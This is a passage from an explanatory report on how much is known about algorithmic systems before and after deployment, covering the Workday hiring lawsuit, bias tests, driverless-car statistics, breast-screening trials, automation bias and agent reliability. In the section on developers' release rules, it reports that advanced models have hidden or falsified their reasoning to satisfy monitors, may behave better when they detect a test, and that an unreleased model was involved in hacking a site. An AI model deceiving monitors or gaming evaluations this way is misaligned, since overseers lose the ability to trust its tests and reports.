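The ratio is 27/30 = 0.9, so the tool passes. The rule can also miss a large gap when most people pass. If 99% of one group and 80% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.81, yet people in the second group are 20 times as likely to fail. With very small groups, one or two people can push the ratio below 0.8 by chance. The guidelines allow for this, and they also let a smaller gap count if it is statistically and practically significant.

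The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, and even a lottery would pass easily. A ratio below 0.8 also does not prove that the tool is at fault, because the groups may differ in qualifications that the job really requires.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 on and was rejected every time. He says one of the jobs had the same requirements as work he was already doing as a contractor for the company that was hiring. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

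He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His résumé did not state his race or age, but it listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, from which software could infer both. His allegations remain unproven, and the courts have so far decided only which claims may proceed and how.

Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If employers delegate a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever does it can be liable as their agent, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person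 in an office.

She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly took part in that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agency liability it seemed nobody would be liable for it.

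Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself discriminated on purpose, and dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency because Mobley had found the jobs himself, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Mobley's are weaker evidence than they may appear. Someone with a 2% chance of success on each of 100 applications would fail at all of them about 13% of the time. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer may have been applying a fixed requirement set by the employer, such as holding a licence, as in the spreadsheet case.

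### The 1.1 billion rejected applications

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed, for now, as a collective action that people over 40 could choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the standard at this stage as close to mere plausibility. The only direct result of meeting it is that the court notifies others who may have the same claim.

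Workday objected that the group would be unmanageably large, because employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. News reports have repeated this figure, but it counts applications, and one person may have sent hundreds. It also covers all rejections through Workday's platform, whether or not AI had scored the applicant. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the group.

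A person belongs to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend hiring them. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the person automatically. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a denied recommendation. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" could too.

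In July 2025 the judge ruled that the age-bias collective action against Workday could still include people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets only existing employees, not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March (HR Dive, 2026), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday could still win the argument later, which would end the age claim without a decision on whether the software was biased.

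On 22 June she allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in any discrimination, whether or not its customers were liable. She struck out one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

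A ruling by another judge on 29 May matters most for finding out whether the tools discriminate. Workday has tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, which made them confidential. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, since Workday had no right to obtain them on demand. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. If companies do this, applicants may never learn what the tests found.

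In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent much larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and told HR Dive that they are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics like race, age, or disability". This is a better defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because an applicant's college or graduation year can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

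The company's stronger argument is that it did not make the decisions. In its November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that more than 11,500 organisations use the software, and that each chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. It also says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject. If all this is right, there may be no single practice for the court to judge, even if some employers' use of the tools was discriminatory.

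Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. Those who gave statements reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts the idea that rejection or silence is a sign of AI screening, but it is weak evidence that the features were fair, because most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

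The plaintiffs will get less federal help than they did at first. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The order does not stop private lawsuits like this one.

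### Testing language models with changed names

Researchers without access to an employer's system can still test a language model directly. They give it the same résumé under different names, so any consistent difference in its ratings must come from the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by their closeness to a job description. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in only 11%. These percentages measure how often a preference was detectable, not how large it was.

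Chat models have produced a different pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

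Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a candidate with a man's name and one with a woman's for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. When they rated résumés one at a time, they scored men and women almost equally. Most models also tended to pick the candidate listed first in the prompt. This advantage is arbitrary, and comparing results for men and women would not reveal it if the order was random.

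The text around a résumé can also affect whether a model discriminates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions against discrimination removed the bias in plain test prompts. The bias returned when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. An employer who tested the model only with plain prompts would have missed this bias.

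The bias depends on the model, the task and the prompt, so there is no single direction to correct for. Employers can now choose much newer models than the ones tested, and none of the experiments tested Workday's tools.

### Are human recruiters worse?

A biased model may still be an improvement on the people it replaces. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An and colleagues found gaps of about the same size, although they estimated the effect of a score rather than counting real replies.

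Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, compared a model with human screeners in a field experiment at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. Candidates the model picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those the screeners picked. The gains came mostly from people without the usual credentials, such as graduates of less selective colleges and applicants nobody had referred. The model could outperform the screeners it learned from because their past decisions were inconsistent. They had let through enough unusual candidates for the data to show that many did well. If they had rejected all such candidates, the model would have learned to reject them too.

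Most employers keep a recruiter in the process, and Workday's defence depends on that recruiter's judgment being independent. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters filling real vacancies, but the result is a clear case of automation bias.

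### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city to have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and combined. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's lawsuit.

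The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. If recruiters read only the top 5% of applications, two groups with equal shares above the median can still have very different chances of having their applications read.

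Few employers published the required documents. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for them on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. This gives an employer with a bad ratio an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

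Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city has relied largely on complaints to find violations, but it received only two complaints in the first two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

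## What should be known before a system is put to use

New York City requires an independent audit before an employer uses a hiring tool. The table shows how much anyone knew about the seven systems before organisations began to rely on them. "None known" means only that no public record mentions one.

| Case | Independent test before use | Error rate known for the place of use | Comparison with existing practice | Pilot | Can the action be undone? |
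|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice matching | None | No | None | On another exam | Visa yes, lost years no |
| Uber test car | None | No | None | The drive was a test | No |
| Police face searches | Some algorithms | No | None known | None known | Time in jail, no |
| Epic sepsis score | None published | At a few health systems | None published | None known | Alert yes, missed case no |
| COMPAS | In other states | Not in Wisconsin | None known | None known | Time in prison, no |
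| Dutch fraud scores | None known | No | None | None known | Money yes, years of debt no |
| Hiring software | None published | None published | None published | None known | Rarely |

Deployers most often lacked the system's error rate in the place where it would be used. They either had no figures or relied on figures from other hospitals and states. Comparisons with existing staff were also missing, and they matter nearly as much, because a court or hospital that knows a tool's error rate can't tell whether the tool is an improvement unless it knows how often its own staff are wrong.

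Not all of the systems are complex. The COMPAS violence scale, the first Epic model and the Dutch scorecard all add up weighted inputs, but deployers still needed to test these formulas to find out how often they were wrong.

The harm from a mistake also varied a great deal. A deployment threshold is the evidence a deployer must have before using a system on real people, and it should be higher when mistakes are severe or permanent. A government about to deport people can't rely on learning from its errors the way a hospital can when it is able to switch off a bad alert the same afternoon.

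### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual convention is to take the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

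p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the actual rate may be far lower. The bound is 3% after 100 trials without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000.

A small test can rule out a high error rate. If ETS had mixed in 300 recordings from people known to have taken their own English tests, and the software and listeners had wrongly matched none of them, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful accusations from voice matching would have been 1%.

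Death rates are much harder to test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Uber's cars had covered at most 560,000 miles on the Tempe route. Even without the fatal crash, that distance would not have ruled out a death rate nearly 500 times the human one.

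Any death during the test raises the distance. The same method gives these figures:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like this use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula.

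The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. Strictly, each software update restarts the count. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other kinds of test. Staged crossings, which could have helped Uber, are one example, but they can't show how often a danger occurs on the road.

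### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has driven nearly as far as that calculation requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The first figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

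This does not mean Waymo is about to pass the 275-million-mile test. That test requires no deaths, while Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The human death rate also includes freeway driving, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

Independent evidence also favors Waymo's cars, though less strongly. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4% higher. The researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies also had to report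 scrapes that most drivers would ignore. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, since only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Some of the advantage may come from how Waymo uses its cars. They often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and they keep to city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, which is the right benchmark for the effect on road deaths but an easier one to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

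Waymo could not have had this evidence before it started. It bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the version is safe enough. It then uses the crash record as a later check. It also expanded in stages, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. Stages help because less severe outcomes are more common, so their rate can be assessed sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that the cars were no worse on that measure. The imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in eight months.

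### The case for not waiting

If driverless cars are this much safer, each year of delay means more deaths. About 32,000 Americans were dying in crashes each year when Kalra and Paddock wrote. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the argument for early release, which is that cars put on the road before they match the average driver may improve faster and save more lives overall. It adds that public reaction to an early crash could stop the industry altogether. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

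Adkins is right that the standard should be human driving, not perfection. But someone still has to show that a given car meets that standard. Waymo's results are not evidence that another company's software does, and Uber had no comparable results in 2018.

The argument applies beyond cars. Judges, recruiters and doctors also make mistakes. In one of the American studies, a model outperformed nine out of ten bail judges. A ban on every untested system would let those human errors continue.

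Another objection is that the seven cases are in this report because something went wrong or somebody complained. An untested system that worked well would have attracted no inquiry or lawsuit. This is the problem of selective labels again, applied to whole systems. The table therefore can't show how often untested systems do harm, or even that the missing tests caused the harm in these cases. Finding that out would require following a large group of systems from the day they went into use, including those nobody complained about.

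The harm caused by delay is a good argument for using a system early only when the delay is long and the benefit large. The argument has some force for driverless cars but very little for voice matching, where a test on known speakers might have taken only weeks and the people waiting for the result were officials who wanted to cancel visas.

### A trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of an AI system for breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the existing practice, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan, and also helped them detect cancers. None of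 the seven systems had been tested in this way before use.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one, either because the screening missed them or because they had not yet developed. Their line is the most important in the table. A screening programme can raise its sensitivity by finding more slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, but that would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

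ecancer reported that AI reduced these later diagnoses by 12%. The trial does not establish that. The rates work out at about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and by a rough calculation this fits anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. What the trial did show is that the AI method was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set. Confirming a true 12% reduction would take more than a million women.

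The clearer benefits were that screening found more cancers, with no increase in false alarms, and that it saved time. In the trial's interim results, radiologists had 44% less reading work. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, calls the method "AI-enabled single reading", but two radiologists still read some of the scans.

None of these results depends on an explanation of why the software rated a particular scan as suspicious. Of the four senses in which people can understand a system, the trial covered error rates and effects on patients, but not the reasons for the software's ratings. This evidence is enough for a health service to decide whether to adopt the method, at least in a country that screens as Sweden does. It is less useful to a radiologist facing one odd score, or to a hospital that buys a new version of the software.

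The trial itself used the system on real people. The researchers did not know the outcome when they began, but they had a comparison group, a plan for measuring harm and at least one radiologist looking at every scan. A deployer who cannot get all the evidence in advance can copy those conditions.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some evidence about systems it classifies as high-risk before they are used. These include hiring software, tools that help officials grant or reclaim public benefits, police face searches, and assessments of whether someone will reoffend. Before putting such a system on the market, the developer must assess its risks, test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, use data that suit the intended setting, and state its accuracy in the instructions. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental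 rights before they first use it. Two people must separately confirm a face-search match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police.

These duties would have filled several, but not all, of the gaps in the table. The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not require a comparison with the existing practice. For most of the uses it lists, the developer carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to test the system.

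As passed, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

### Agents have no single error rate

Testing of this kind depends on knowing what the system is for. A sepsis score has one task, and a hospital can count how often the score is wrong. People may ask the same agent to fix a program and plan a trip, and no sample of tasks represents everything they will ask it to do.

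Even within one kind of work, the results vary too much for an average to mean much. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks written by experts, with five runs each. Average scores ranged from 2.5% on the hardest task to 69.5% on the easiest. Of 699 pairings of a model with a task, only 26 earned full marks on every run, and only 14 earned nothing on every run. In nearly all the others, the agent did part of the job or succeeded only some of the time. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, and each was ahead on some of them. A company choosing between them would need to test its own work. (The tasks were meant to be hard, so these scores are lower than an agent would get on routine jobs.)

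Small errors also compound over long tasks. If the steps are independent and every one must succeed, the chance of finishing a task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

Real agents can do better than this by noticing and fixing their mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors performs like the second row. Agents can also do worse if an early misunderstanding spoils every later step. Testing whole tasks is therefore safer than multiplying the success rates of individual steps. By the 3/n rule, 300 complete runs without a failure would show a success rate of at least 99%, but only for tasks like those in the test.

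Agents are built on models that can be unreliable despite high average scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get the variants right consistently across repeated tries. Each of the five could solve some version of every problem, so their failures were due to inconsistency.

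The researchers started from questions that at least one model got wrong, so everyday questions would produce fewer failures. They tested single answers rather than agents, but an agent relies on such answers at every step, and a person who has seen it succeed once may trust it with the next variant of the task.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Other benchmarks have found the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) first confirmed that people could answer its 2,876 questions, then found consistent failures in the models it tested. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models answering directly with the same models working as agents on 387 tasks. Working as an agent cut the number of misidentified objects, people or roles from 181 to 147, but barely changed how often the models mistook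 overlap in a picture for alignment in space (102 cases against 101). An agent that works from a screen or camera can therefore start from a wrong reading, and more steps will not reliably correct it.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked mathematical conjectures it thought it could settle and estimated its chance of success on each. The estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. If the same holds for other work, a deployer could use an agent's stated confidence to decide which results a person should check first, but not to decide that a task is safe to leave unchecked.

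A deployer can control what the agent is allowed to do. It can limit the agent to a few kinds of task, test it on those, and let it act alone only where someone can undo the result. The deployer needs far less evidence that an agent is reliable if it drafts refunds for a clerk to approve than if it sends the money itself.

### Developers' release rules

Developers have their own rules for releasing a model, and these mostly concern much larger dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires the company to review a safety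 case before releasing a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels.

Developers write the rules their models must meet and judge whether they have met them. Proposals in the US Congress to let the government block dangerous models are not yet law. A model can meet the developers' rules even if nobody knows how often it will book the wrong hospital bed. Whoever deploys it to book beds has to provide evidence of how often it makes that mistake.

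Some of the developers' own staff doubt that the rules are enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources were anonymous and may not be typical, so we can't tell from the story how common these doubts are, but the people raising them have seen test results that outsiders haven't.

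The most serious problem Mills's sources raise for testing is that the models may detect when they are being watched. The sources say the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in the test. A pneumonia model cannot deliberately break that assumption, but if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even thousands of clean trials may reveal little about what it will do afterwards.

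OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Mills's reporting supports this, since she attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A system that can act is in use as soon as the developer's staff give it network access, which may be months before any release rule applies.

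## Whether errors are noticed once a system is in use

Tests done before release no longer cover a system once people start relying on it, so somebody has to notice its mistakes. In the seven cases, the organisation using the system was seldom the one that noticed them. The table shows the time from the first known use to the first public evidence of a problem. It has eight rows because the hiring case involves two tools, Amazon's and Workday's.

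| Case | In use from | Who or what exposed the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice matching | 2014 | Students' lawsuits, later government auditors | 1 year (audit: 5) |
| Uber test car | 2016 | A death | 18 months |
| Face searches in Detroit | 2017 or earlier | A wrongly arrested man | About 3 years |
| Epic sepsis score | 2018 | University researchers | 3 years |
| COMPAS in Broward County | 2013 or earlier | Journalists | At least 3 years |
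| Dutch fraud scores | 2013 | The data protection authority | 7 years |
| Amazon's résumé tool | 2014 | Its own developers | About 1 year (public: 4) |
| Workday's screening tools | Unclear | A lawsuit, still undecided | Unknown |

Amazon found the bias itself, and other companies may have fixed problems without telling anyone, so the table probably exaggerates the part outsiders play.

People who were wrongly accused often recognised the error at once. Robert Williams knew he had not stolen any watches, but nobody could tell from his case alone how often Detroit's searches went wrong. To measure error rates, outsiders needed records that organisations rarely hand over, such as the Dutch scorecards or the files of Michigan's hospital patients.

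### Claims nobody checks

The organisations had plenty of records, but these often left out the cases that would have revealed the errors. An office usually learns whether a decision was right only if it follows up the case, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose two benefit offices each receive 10,000 claims and use a model to pick 400 for checking.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
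| Claims flagged and checked | 400 | 400 |
| Mistakes found | 200 | 200 |
| Claims never checked | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Mistakes among the unchecked claims | 300 | 2,000 |
| Share of all mistakes the model caught | 40% | 9% |

Neither office can see the last two rows, so both managers will report that half of their checks find a mistake, and neither can tell that office B's model misses nearly every mistake. If each office also checked 200 unflagged claims at random, A would find about 6 mistakes and B about 42. The sample would be too small to measure A's catch rate precisely, since 6 mistakes would be consistent with a rate from about 25% to 65%, but the difference between the offices would be obvious.

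Errors are harder for an employer to notice, because it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. To find out, it would have to interview, and sometimes hire, a few people its software had turned down. A court can hardly release defendants at random, but researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones, as they did in New York.

Records can also fail to show that an accusation was wrong. A Dutch parent who did not answer a letter seemed to have been correctly flagged, and a student who left Britain without appealing seemed to have cheated.

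Sepsis is easier to study because patients fall ill whether or not the score flags them. But a successful alert can be counted as a false alarm. If an early warning leads to antibiotics and the infection clears, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Organisations usually answer such worries by saying that a person checks the output. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how well this works. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

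| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The last column shows how well reviewers catch the software's errors. The best group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could catch an error.

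These percentages do not carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, and a radiologist with a real patient may look more carefully. The system's 30% error rate may also matter, because frequent mistakes should make people suspicious, so rare ones might be even harder to catch. It is hard to say whether people would notice more errors in a clinic or fewer.

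Newer experiments suggest that expertise can sometimes protect against bad advice. In 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

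People who change their minds after seeing the software's output may be correcting an oversight rather than showing automation bias. In a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital could not distinguish useful second looks from deference by counting changed ratings alone.

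### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks findings like these undermine policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 of these policies. It argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising bad systems. An agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that an official makes the final decision, and can answer critics by promising supervision instead of improving or dropping the tool.

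Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

Several of the cases fit his argument. Uber relied on an operator but did not check that the operator was watching the road. ETS's two listeners reassured the Home Office, although nobody had measured how often they caught a false match. But poor review may still be better than none. In Dane County, following the bail tool automatically would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge. West Fargo's police had the same face match for Angela Lipps as Fargo's police, but charged nobody because they wanted more evidence.

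West Fargo's officers only had to ask for evidence that did not come from the software. They could do this without being better than it at comparing faces. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture or hears the same recording can add much less. The aneurysm readers' results suggest that time and expertise also help.

Green's demand for evidence is therefore easier to defend than a general rejection of human review. A deployer can meet it by planting known errors in a reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. The test also has to include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that people also reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm.

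### Sentences nobody spoke

Software that generates text can make up something fluent and entirely new, which is harder for a reviewer to spot than a classifier's wrong choice from a fixed list. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, usually transcribes very accurately but sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody said.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues transcribed 13,140 short recordings twice with Whisper in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Invented text tends to differ between runs, so the researchers looked for passages that changed and checked them by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses invented text that is the same in both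 runs.

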